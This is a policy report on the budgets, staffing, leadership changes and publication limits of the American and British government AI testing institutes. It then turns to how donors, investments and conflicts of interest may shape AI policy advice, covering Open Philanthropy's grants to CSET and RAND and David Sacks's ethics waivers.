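The United States and Britain have tried to build that permanent expertise by employing people to test AI models. The American team, at NIST in the Commerce Department, began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026 the administration had renamed it again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence". Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, is part of the science and technology ministry.

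Testing a model well takes more than a standard exam. IFP, a Washington think tank that wants a larger American centre, points out that a model's best performance depends on the software around it, so testers have to try many set-ups to find out what it can do. They may then read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly, found the answer by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty. Testers improve with practice, which is one reason to employ them instead of borrowing them.

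### What each institute has to work with

The American centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British budget at almost six times the American one. That ratio is lower mainly because Transformer counts the American budget as $15 million, including half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. By either ratio, Britain spends roughly $80 million to $90 million. The loan covered fiscal years 2025 and 2026, and the latter ended in September, so $10 million is probably the better guide to the centre's current budget.

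IFP's cost estimates give an idea of how few people that pays for. They assume a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, which comes to about $350,000 a year with benefits and running costs. IFP then adds 10% for other overheads, and 18% of the new total for contracts and computing:

> $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $454,000 per person
>
> $10 million ÷ $454,000 ≈ 22 people
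>
> $15 million ÷ $454,000 ≈ 33 people

These are estimates of how many staff the money could pay for, not actual headcounts, but they are consistent with Transformer's report that the British institute has more than three times as many people as the American one. The British institute says it has over 100 technical staff, according to AI Directory, a minor website.

| | CAISSI | UK AI Security Institute |
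|---|---|---|
| Budget | $10 million to $15 million a year | Roughly $80 million to $90 million a year |
| Staff | Perhaps 20 to 35, judging from the budget | Over 100 technical staff |
| Pay | Up to $195,200 on the ordinary scale in 2025, with special routes above it | High enough to attract some people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Power over developers | None | None, but its work feeds into regulation |
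| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Developers' consent |
| Publication since June 2026 | Assessments of Chinese models, and general guidance | Results for named models |
| Ties to political leaders | An informal line to the White House, reported in November 2026 | Its technology chief also advises the prime minister |

IFP estimates that the centre needs $84 million, close to what Britain spends. It also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the government's budget, but that comparison is not very useful because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* puts the cost at $67 million to $155 million a year, plus at least $155 million to set up, partly for high-security computing.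 The administration requested $27 million for 2027, before Anthropic released Mythos.

Money doesn't explain all of the difference. When OpenAI and Anthropic released their latest models in mid-2026, their safety documents listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found and none that the American centre had found. The centre may have reported flaws privately, but the British results show that a foreign government's testers can get access to American models and find problems worth fixing.

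Neither institute can block the release of an AI model. According to Transformer, the British one has more influence because it works with other agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre and its leaders know people in government. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2025, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, became the British institute's interim director.

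The American centre also has duties that may conflict. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and research. The centre is supposed to look for dangers in companies' models, help the companies write voluntary standards, and guard them against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. A tester can do all three honestly, but a company might reasonably expect an office with these duties to be somewhat sympathetic to it.

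### The first two directors of 2026

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, and left in February 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025). In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, who had done research at both companies, to lead the centre, but he lost the job within days.

Accounts differ on whether Burns had started the job. Transformer reported that the White House intervened four days into Burns's tenure, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. MeriTalk cited a Washington Post story that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised where the new director had worked. But Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still onboarding when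 the department chose Chris Fall instead. According to a note on that article, an earlier version said Burns would leave the centre.

Both versions could be true, since a new director can have the title before finishing the paperwork. The difference would matter if Burns had a right to keep the job, because withdrawing an offer is usually easier than dismissing someone. It matters less to the next Anthropic researcher the government tries to recruit, because in both versions the administration chose a specialist and then changed its mind, reportedly over a former employer that was publicly known.

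Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. On 5 May, soon after Fall took over, the centre announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let it test their models before release. The Commerce Department then removed the details from its website without explanation, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. The deletion makes the agreements harder for outsiders to check, though it doesn't mean they ended.

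The Next Web also reported that several federal officials had questioned whether government should have early access at all, since foreign spies might target it. The concern is serious, because an office holding several companies' unreleased models would be an attractive place to break into, and one with $10 million a year can't spend much on guarding them.

### The June order and who does the testing

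The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 created a second system for testing models. It works in roughly four steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified set of tests that measure a model's ability to carry out cyber operations.
2. They decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before its wider release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.
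4. The NSA's director decides whether the model is covered, and when to share the assessment with developers and researchers.

The third step is voluntary, so a developer can decline to share its model. But the export controls on Anthropic's models later that month showed that the government had other ways to apply pressure.

The order gave NIST only a consulting role on the tests and the voluntary framework, according to Horizon. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a Wall Street Journal report that some officials thought the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. There are strong reasons to involve the NSA, which has many skilled cyber specialists and can use secret knowledge of how foreign hackers work. But a developer may be less willing to hand its model to an intelligence agency than to a standards office, and the public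 will see less of the results.

It is less clear who tests what once a model arrives. CAISSI officially leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The NSA's AI security centre has reportedly worked with it on evaluations and is the obvious place for the classified cyber tests. The Energy Department's weapons laboratories could also do classified work, since they have secure buildings and experts on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The order's tests cover only cyber ability, so early warning that a model could help someone make a pathogen still seems to depend largely on CAISSI's voluntary agreements.

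Thirty days is a short time for a small team. In October, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that six developers were part of a new accord with the White House. Suppose each of them submitted a model every two months. The government would receive 36 models a year, and at 30 days each, about three would be in testing at any time (36 × 30 ÷ 365). If CAISSI had 20 testers, it could put six or seven on each model, with nobody left to test Chinese models or design new tests. Companies also tend to release models close together, so the workload in some weeks would be much heavier than average.

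Good tests may not matter if officials don't use them. Transformer reported that Fall received a briefing on what Anthropic's newest models could do, and that the centre seems to have tested one of them days before the government restricted it. The results apparently had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle between senior officials and business leaders with access to the president. Transformer's article argues for a stronger centre, but its account is consistent with the order, which gave NIST only a small role.

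The accord may give the testers another job, assessing standards written by the industry. In September Trump asked leading developers for "tremendous self-policing", and by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor them. Daws reported that Jay Clayton might let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. Such a body could pay well and hire quickly, but officials would still need their own testers to assess its standards.

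### What the centre stopped publishing

About a week after the June order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's summary, the instruction came amid concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre was expected to keep testing models internally.

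The centre still publishes some research, so ABC News's statement in November that it had "stopped publishing its research" is too broad. On 17 July NIST (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. NIST found that GLM-5.2 might resist some attacks better than other Chinese models of this kind, but warned that people who run the model themselves can get round its safeguards. The same month, the American and British institutes jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), on another Chinese model.

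According to NSA (2026), the centre also joined the NSA and CISA in October in issuing advice on preparing for incidents involving AI. In November, NIST asked for comments on draft methods for measuring uplift, the extra ability people gain by using a model, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The comment period runs until 22 February 2027.

NIST's list of publications since June names only Chinese models, so the pause seems to have affected mainly reports on American models. A hospital choosing software can therefore read the American government's view of GLM-5.2 but no comparable recent report on Claude or GPT. For those models, it has to rely on the developers' own documents or on British reports. In July, UK AISI also published cyber test results for GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

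Even the reports on Chinese models may no longer include findings on propaganda and censorship, according to reporting cited in Khanna (2026), a letter from the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China. The administration's own AI plan had directed the centre to research this and publish "as appropriate", which left officials free to stop publishing. Khanna asked the commerce secretary whether the tests would continue.

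### Fall's resignation and the line to the White House

Fall resigned in July after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment had always been temporary, though the department's April statement, as Mitchell quoted it, called Fall simply "the next Director". Khanna asked in a letter why the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall, but also wrote that Fall had resigned. The evidence of White House involvement is much stronger in Burns's case.

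Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University, became acting director while also running NIST, a job Raman had started three weeks earlier. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but still had not done so in early November.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices, according to a story ABC News carried on 8 November. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

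Critics fear that political appointees could soften or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry, and that politics could enter decisions on cybersecurity and biological weapons. An informal line makes interference harder to detect because nobody has to record who saw a draft or asked for a change. The pause in reports on American models makes it harder still because outsiders can't compare the testers' findings with officials' later statements.

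Others think the connection could give a neglected office more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June support this view, because the centre's tests seem to have had little influence when other people had the president's attention. Britain's experience also suggests that testers can be close to political leaders and still publish. An adviser to the prime minister helps run its institute, which has continued to report results on named models.

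The reporting line can't explain everything critics dislike. Officials paused the centre's reports in June, and Khanna complained about missing propaganda findings in August. Both happened before the centre got the reporting line that the former officials described as recent, so restoring its formal distance from the White House would not by itself bring the reports back.

### Pay and length of service

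Higher pay would help the centre compete for people who could work at a frontier developer, and NIST already has ways to pay senior specialists above the ordinary limit. Paying 20 specialists $300,000 each instead of $195,200 would cost about $2.1 million more a year, which is a fifth of a $10 million budget but only 2.5% of the $84 million that IFP recommends. The centre could afford both higher pay and more testers only with the larger budget.

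The case against a $300,000 salary is that it still can't match the shares a company can offer, and colleagues on the ordinary pay scale may resent it. Some excellent people have also joined for less. Transformer wrote in July that the centre had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, though a centre of 20 or 30 people would struggle to replace someone like him.

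Fixed terms suit specialists who would accept lower pay for two years but not for a career. They also bring in people who have recent experience of how developers build models. IFP suggests hiring more engineers at the start to build the tests, then moving staff to other work, because a finished test can run for years. That lifespan seems optimistic for frontier AI, where models can become too capable for a test within months. A sensible mix would combine fixed-term staff with enough permanent staff to remember why earlier tests failed.

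### Protecting the director and the office

Burns's removal is the obvious argument for giving the director a fixed term and allowing dismissal only for misconduct or poor performance. Someone who can lose the job over a past employer may hesitate to publish a result that the White House dislikes. But voters hold the president responsible for national security, and a president who cannot dismiss a distrusted director can consult someone else. Officials made a decision on Anthropic's models without the centre's staff, and did not need to dismiss them to do so.

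Congress could protect the centre rather than its director. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would write the centre's present duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Transformer argues that this would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish the centre, and might help it recruit. The bill would not require anyone to act on the centre's findings. Congress could provide a more modest protection by requiring the government to tell it within 30 days why a director was removed. That explanation would have answered part of Khanna's letter.

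Some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre out of the Commerce Department, because Commerce exists to promote business. The Energy Department has secure laboratories and the Pentagon has military expertise. But a move would take months of a small staff's time, and both departments keep more of their work secret than NIST does.

### A duty to publish

Politicians in both parties want the centre to publish more. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, argued that published research helps American developers and lets businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Publication also lets outside researchers find mistakes in the tests and makes it harder for an official to claim falsely that a model passed.

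An attacker could also learn from a detailed report which weaknesses to use, or a rival government could learn what American testers can't yet detect. Developers who share models voluntarily might stop if the results embarrassed them, though that seems less likely given that OpenAI and Anthropic themselves listed flaws the British institute had found.

Congress could require a short public report within, say, 90 days of a model's release, after the developer has had time to fix what the testers found. The report would give the main results and the method, and a classified annex would hold any instructions for an attack. Deciding who may grant exceptions to publication is the difficult part. If the officials who approved a release can also withhold the test results, they will be tempted to do so when the results are bad. An inspector general, who investigates a department from within, would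 have less reason to hide them.

### Hiring from the companies under test

People who have built frontier models know where to look for faults and which of a developer's assurances to doubt. Excluding them would leave the government with testers who have learned about the newest models mainly from the companies' own documents. But a former employee may still own shares, want to return one day, or have left angry, and any of these could affect their judgement of whether a model is dangerous.

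The usual remedy for this conflict of interest is to keep new staff away from their former employer's models for a year or two, which is difficult for a small centre. If three of its six cyber testers came from Anthropic, it would lose half the team whenever Anthropic submitted a model. In a team of 20, the absence of the same three people would have little effect. Excluding a director who came from Anthropic is harder, because someone else would have to approve every finding on one of the most important developers. Burns could have handed those decisions to a deputy, which would have resolved most of the conflict and let the centre keep its choice of director.

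## Funding, conflicts of interest and independence

The White House knew where Collin Burns had worked, and reportedly objected to it. Officials often know much less about who funded the papers they read. If they find out, they still have to work out how the money could have affected the advice, because a donor who rewrites a draft causes a different problem from one who only funds people they already agree with.

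### Four ways money can bias advice

Donors probably have influence mostly by choosing whom to fund. Suppose 40 researchers study chip exports, and half of them want tighter controls. If a foundation pays ten of those 20 to work full time in Washington, officials will hear mainly from supporters of controls. An investigation would find nothing wrong, because every researcher is honest and none has changed their mind. Officials can correct for this only by seeking out researchers who were not paid to come to Washington.

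Donors can also steer conclusions, for example by asking for changes to a draft or by renewing a grant only if they like the results. This usually leaves evidence in emails and contracts, though outsiders rarely see it.

Advisers may censor themselves without hearing from a donor. Human Rights Foundation's *A Known Unknown* gives a possible example from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. The center's published statement on Saudi Arabia asked the US government only to "take additional steps to reassess" the relationship, and left out a call for specific punishments. The United Arab Emirates, a Saudi partner, was among the center's top donors. Readers can't tell from the published text whether the Emirates influenced the wording, an editor worried about the donor's reaction, or an editor simply thought the stronger demand unwise. An adviser who hopes to work for an AI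 company has a similar reason to leave out a paragraph the company might dislike.

Finally, officials may have financial interests of their own. An official who owns part of an AI company can profit from a decision on AI rules even if no donor or employer is involved. American criminal law deals mainly with this problem and does much less about the other three.

### The grants to CSET and RAND

The best-documented dispute over money in AI policy concerns Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of its money. Open Philanthropy publishes its grants, as does the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, in entries such as *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*.

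| Recipient | Date | Sum | Purpose | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019 | $55 million over five years | Launching the centre | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8 million | General support, particularly for AI and security | Good Ventures |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38.92 million over three years | General support | Good Ventures |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training and a research fund | Open Philanthropy |
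| RAND | May 2023 | $16.5 million | Biosecurity | Good Ventures |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training, research, the graduate school and a China centre | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training and research | Good Ventures |
| RAND | July 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | August 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Good Ventures |
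| RAND | May 2025 | $2.5 million | Training, research, the graduate school and a China centre | Good Ventures |

The three CSET grants total $101.9 million. The Washington Examiner reported $97 million, probably by adding the first grant to the $42 million increase that CSET announced. RAND received $32 million for work on technology and $16.5 million for biosecurity.

CSET depended on Open Philanthropy far more than RAND did. Open Philanthropy provided almost all of CSET's money in its first years, according to the Examiner. RAND has more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors, and does most of its research for governments and other public or non-profit bodies, according to its *How We're Funded*. But Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND went to a few programmes, which could depend on it even if RAND as a whole does not.

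RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend Open Philanthropy's gifts at his discretion. The donor openly chose people who shared its concerns. When it paid Matheny to start CSET in 2019, it wrote that he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money and was unusually attentive to the risks of new technology. It also thought security officials were often too focused on technological superiority, which could make accidents and arms races more likely. Helen Toner, one of CSET's founding staff, had worked for Open Philanthropy.

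In its 2019 explanation, Open Philanthropy also worried that heavy government involvement in AI, especially regulation, could come too early and do harm, and that CSET might bring this about by accident. This is evidence against the idea that it was buying regulation. CSET's best-known work helped inform the chip controls, which Jake Sullivan justified by the need for a large lead over rivals. That reasoning is close to the preoccupation with superiority that Open Philanthropy had criticised. Open Philanthropy may have changed its mind, or decided that slowing China would make a dangerous race less likely, but the mismatch is some evidence that it did not dictate CSET's conclusions.

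Open Philanthropy had also warned that it would need to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He went to the White House in March 2021, and Open Philanthropy made the $38.92 million grant five months later. In The Hoya's *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, CSET's next director, Dewey Murdick, said the money gave staff "more freedom to explore", and Tessa Baker, the director of operations, said the donor could trust CSET to pursue the mission set out in the grant agreement. These statements are compatible because researchers can choose their own papers within a subject that a donor chose.

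### Moskovitz's Anthropic shares and Cruz's letters

The grants caused a political dispute mainly because Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round. The round raised $124 million in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Ben Buchanan joined the White House. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had joined the company by February 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported.

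Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic reportedly grew to about $500 million. In 2025 he transferred it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, so he no longer profits if Anthropic does well. But the charity does, and it would then have more to give to research groups, perhaps including some that advise officials on how to regulate Anthropic.

Senator Ted Cruz raised the matter in July 2024 in letters to the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission, the Transportation Department and the National Science Foundation. By then agencies had finished every task that President Biden's AI order set for its first 180 days, but had hired only 150 people for AI jobs. Cruz suspected that staff on IPA assignments had done much of the work. In his letter to the science foundation, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he cited "reasonable concerns" that such staff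 were shaping policy to benefit their funders. He also cited a press report that Moskovitz was paying for fellows at the National Security Council and the Defense and Commerce Departments.

The Senate Commerce Committee's announcement of Cruz's investigation, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, described the suspected staff as "Big Tech AI employees". That can't be right for people on IPA assignments, because the law excludes for-profit companies. Cruz's complaint about secrecy was better founded. Agencies don't have to report these assignments to the government's central personnel office, so a member of Congress can't simply look up who is paying whom. The National Science Foundation alone requested funding for 1,630 such posts, and its budget request did not identify the home organisations. Most of the posts may have had nothing to do with AI.

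On 13 September Cruz wrote to Matheny about RAND's part in drafting Biden's order. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, Cruz listed several connections between RAND and AI companies:

- Matheny was one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company.
- Tasha McCauley, who worked part-time for RAND, had recently left OpenAI's board.
- Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million for AI work in 2023.
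- Matheny sat on the board of Horizon, which also had money from Open Philanthropy and placed fellows at RAND.

Cruz gave RAND two weeks to explain its role and name everyone who had worked on the order, along with any staff paid by another organisation for their work at RAND since January 2021.

Some of Cruz's letter is wrong or exaggerated. He called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, but its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. Matheny's seat on Anthropic's trust is a more serious matter, because a trust member has a continuing responsibility for the company and a grant recipient does not. Cruz's evidence for the seat was an Anthropic announcement of 19 September 2023. It does not show that Matheny was still a member a year later, but it does show that he was one about six weeks before Biden signed an order that put new duties on companies like Anthropic. RAND's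 answer that Matheny had no role in writing the order is therefore important. If that is correct, he stayed out of it, as an official with a conflict of interest would have had to. RAND could settle the point by publishing a record of who worked on the drafts.

### The records published in April 2026

Records that the Washington Examiner obtained show that Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits while he worked in the White House, and that the government reimbursed the university at the end of each month. Taxpayers therefore covered the cost, which in his case answers the most specific complaint about donor-funded staff. Other IPA staff may have had different arrangements.

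Buchanan told the Examiner that he had carefully followed the law and ethics rules and took direction only from Biden and senior aides. He pointed out that Congress passed the personnel law to bring technical academics into government, and that both Biden and Trump had used it to hire AI experts. The Examiner acknowledged that Buchanan's and Matheny's ties to CSET do not mean its donors dictated their views, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

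There are good answers to the charge that funders steered policy toward chip controls. The published records contain no request for the controls from Moskovitz or Open Philanthropy. In 2025 Anthropic did urge the Trump administration to keep them, but they had begun more than two years earlier. The controls probably help Anthropic by holding back Chinese competitors, but they help every other American developer in the same way, and many politicians with no link to Anthropic support them.

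The replies are weaker on who gets to be an expert. In 2019 Open Philanthropy could decide, almost alone, that Washington would have a large research centre on AI and security, and two years later the White House hired from it. A donor with other concerns might have paid for a centre on AI and employment, and officials would have met different people. Nobody acted improperly in this account, and Open Philanthropy may well have chosen good people, but it had more say than most voters over which experts officials would know.

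Horizon has faced the same criticism. A critic quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* accused the AI industry of placing its own staff in Congress. Horizon replied that its fellowship does not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for ideology. Not screening for ideology is a reasonable safeguard, but it may not produce a mix of views, because if most applicants are already worried about AI, most fellows will be too.

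### Companies, military contractors and foreign governments

According to the most recent count, in the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026), the top 75 American foreign policy think tanks received more than $25 million from foreign governments and $7 million from Pentagon contractors in 2024. The real sums are probably higher, because about 40% of the think tanks disclose no donors.

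An earlier version of the tracker covered 50 think tanks from 2019 to 2023. Contractors gave them more than $34.7 million, according to Sludge's *This Testimony Is Sponsored by Lockheed Martin* (2025), and foreign governments gave over $110 million, according to The Truth International. Those totals average about $7 million and $22 million a year, so the 2024 figures don't show a clear increase, especially as the newer count covers 50% more think tanks. Only nine of the original 50 were fully transparent about their funding, while 23 were partly transparent and 18 disclosed nothing.

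The Quincy Institute, itself a think tank, suggested that this money might explain why so many think tanks supported the war the United States launched against Iran in February 2026. It might, but contractors may also prefer to fund analysts who were already hawkish. Funding totals can't distinguish between these explanations, but knowing whether any think tank changed its position after a large gift arrived or ended would help.

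The tracker is also of limited use for AI policy. It covers foreign governments, the US government and Pentagon contractors, but it omits foundations and includes technology companies only if they do military work. Yet foundations give large sums. Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET alone were about three times what the contractors gave all 50 think tanks in five years, and nearly as much as the foreign governments gave them.

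AI and chip companies have more obvious interests than foundations do. A chip maker wants to sell to more countries. A large AI developer may welcome safety rules that it already meets and smaller rivals can't afford, or it may want no rules. When one of these companies funds a think tank, officials should look hardest at the papers that support the donor's position. People who made their money in the industry also fund advisers. According to a 2022 Politico report that Cruz cited, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt used the IPA system to fund his associates' posts in the White House science office.

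Donations may soon far exceed these sums. All seven co-founders of Anthropic have promised to donate 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated that this would come to $37.8 billion if the company went public at its valuation at the time. That is nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving has donated in total. If 1% went to AI policy research, the field would receive $378 million, and many of the groups that assess Anthropic's models or its political proposals could come to depend on money from Anthropic shares. Donors could reduce the problem by selling the shares first and giving through a body they don't control.

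Foreign governments may want arms sales, protection from criticism or a say in American technology rules. In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked the Justice Department whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit, had registered under the law on foreign agents, FedScoop reported. The centre had planned to host a conference in San Francisco with Britain's AI testing institute. Cruz also complained in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) that the Biden administration was coordinating with Britain and the EU without clear direction from Congress. His letter requested information and did not establish that anyone had broken the law. Britain is a close ally whose testers have found flaws in American models, so a rule that discouraged such contact would do some harm. But officials should know when a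 foreign government is helping to organise an event.

### David Sacks's investments

Donors usually influence officials indirectly. David Sacks had a more direct interest, because he advised the president on AI and cryptocurrency while still holding investments in technology companies.

Before Sacks took the job, he and his firm, Craft Ventures, sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency holdings, at least $85 million of it his own, according to an ethics memo cited in *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025). He also sold holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI. But he and Craft Ventures still had more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public (2025).

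In March 2025 Sacks received two ethics waivers, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. According to the newspaper investigation *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025), the waivers described his remaining investments as "not so substantial" as to influence his work. David Warrington, the White House counsel, signed the cryptocurrency waiver. A month earlier, Trump had dismissed the head of the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees federal ethics rules, according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver for His AI Crypto Czar*.

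Waivers are fairly routine for advisers who come from business. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, objected to the breadth of these and called them "sham ethics waivers" that lacked a rigorous, objective analysis. The count of 400 investments doesn't show how serious the conflicts are, because nearly every software firm now has some tie to AI and many of the stakes may be small. An outsider would need to know the stakes' value and which decisions could change it. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, senators complained that Sacks's financial disclosure form was not public, so outsiders could not check the facts behind the waiver.

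Sacks was an unpaid special government employee, which let him keep his job at Craft Ventures. Senator Warren's office (2025) argued in a letter that such employees get looser ethics rules because they serve no more than 130 days a year, or about two and a half days a week. The case for looser rules weakens as the job becomes more important, even if the days stay within the limit, because an adviser who shapes the president's whole AI agenda can affect many companies while working half the week.

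Sacks could also use one of the arguments made for Buchanan. Investors often put money into industries they already believe in, so Sacks may have favoured light rules for AI long before he had power over them. Even if he did, he would still have gained personally if his advice raised the value of his companies, whereas nobody has shown that Buchanan's income depended on chip policy.

### What American law covers

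Section 208 of the federal criminal code bars executive branch officials from taking part in matters that affect their own finances or an outside employer's. It also covers the interests of a spouse, a minor child or a company that the official is negotiating to join. A wilful violation is punishable by up to five years in prison.

An official whose investment creates a conflict of interest can sell it, stay out of matters that could affect its value (recusal) or get a waiver. Whoever appointed the official can grant the waiver after deciding that the investment is too small to affect the official's work. The people who want someone's advice may therefore also decide whether that person's investments are a problem.

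| Rule | Who has to follow it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Section 208 | Executive branch staff, including temporary staff and people on IPA assignments | Congress, outside advisers, and the investments of an employer's donors |
| Recusal | Officials with a conflict and no waiver | Conflicts that officials overlook or don't report |
| Financial disclosure | Senior officials report publicly; many temporary advisers report in confidence | Most people at think tanks |
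| Limits after leaving office | Former officials who contact the government for someone else | Advice given privately to a new employer |

The limits on officials after they leave office depend on the job they held. Former officials may never represent others in a specific matter they worked on, and for two years they may not do so in matters that were under their responsibility in their last year. Senior officials may not lobby their old department for one year after leaving, and the most senior may not for two.

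In the dispute over CSET, the most relevant gap in conflict-of-interest law concerns donors' investments. Section 208 covered Georgetown's financial interests while Buchanan was in the White House, because Georgetown employed him. It did not cover Moskovitz's interest in Anthropic, although his money had largely paid for the centre where Buchanan had worked. Extending the law to every donor would be impractical, since a large university has thousands of them. A narrower rule could require anyone on an IPA assignment to name any donor who provides more than, say, a fifth of the budget of the centre they come from.

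Outside advisers have still fewer obligations. A think tank researcher can send the White House a draft order without saying who pays their salary. Freeman (2023), in *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate*, notes that American think tanks don't have to disclose their donors publicly. The Quincy Institute says witnesses before Congress rarely volunteer possible funding conflicts. House rules require outside witnesses to report federal and foreign government money related to the hearing, but not gifts from companies or foundations.

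Freeman wants Congress to make think tanks disclose money from governments and government contractors. Freeman also wants think tanks to declare relevant funding in each publication, which would probably help officials more because few of them will search a website for donors before a meeting. The congressional requirement would not cover money from a private foundation such as Open Philanthropy.

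Medical research has stricter rules. Researchers who take money from the National Institutes of Health must disclose significant financial interests, and their institution must review and manage any conflict. RAND's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Public Health Service-Funded Research* sets out how RAND applies those federal rules. RAND has its own policy for its other work, including AI research that a foundation pays for. *Research Integrity* describes that policy, which includes mandatory disclosure, screening projects for conflicts, and naming the funder of published research. These rules are sensible, but RAND itself enforces them.

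### A checklist, applied to CSET

Suppose a Commerce Department official receives a CSET paper supporting tighter limits on chip exports to China. The official can't investigate the centre but can ask seven questions, several of which CSET's *Funding Policy* answers.

1. Who pays, and how much of the budget? CSET lists its donors by size of gift, which is better than most think tanks manage. But its top band is simply "$10,000,000+", so a reader can't tell that Open Philanthropy gave ten times that. Two of the smaller entries are anonymous.

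2. Would any funder gain or lose from the recommendation? Nvidia would lose sales, and it has given CSET less than $15,000. Google's charitable arm has given at least $1 million, and Google might gain if its Chinese rivals had fewer chips. Open Philanthropy's main donor had a large stake in Anthropic, which supports the controls.

3. Who chose the question, and could a funder change the answer? CSET says its agenda comes from policymakers' questions and its own staff. The official could ask whether any donor saw a draft.

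4. What did the researchers think before they got the money? Open Philanthropy wrote in 2019 that it shared many of Matheny's concerns. That makes steering less likely, but it also makes CSET's choice of subjects less surprising.

5. Has the organisation published anything its funders would dislike? Research that supports chip controls can't have pleased Nvidia, though a gift that small would be easy to lose. A paper critical of Anthropic or of Open Philanthropy's other projects would be better evidence.

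6. What are the researchers' own interests, including the next job they want? Staff have to declare outside interests in an internal register. CSET reviews it regularly and when projects begin, and may remove someone from a project. Outsiders can't see the register, and it would probably not record a hope of joining an AI company.

7. Can someone with different funding check the main claim? CSET's argument rests on whether Chinese firms can make substitutes for American chips. Engineers, trade data and Nvidia's own customers can all provide evidence on that.

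By these tests CSET is a fairly good source on the facts about chips, but the official has more reason for caution about the recommendation. CSET states that it does not advocate for policies, but it allows its researchers to assess which actions would improve security, and Emily Weinstein proposed a new export control regime while she worked there. The official should read such a paper as open advocacy by well-informed people, and ask someone who opposes the controls to respond to it.

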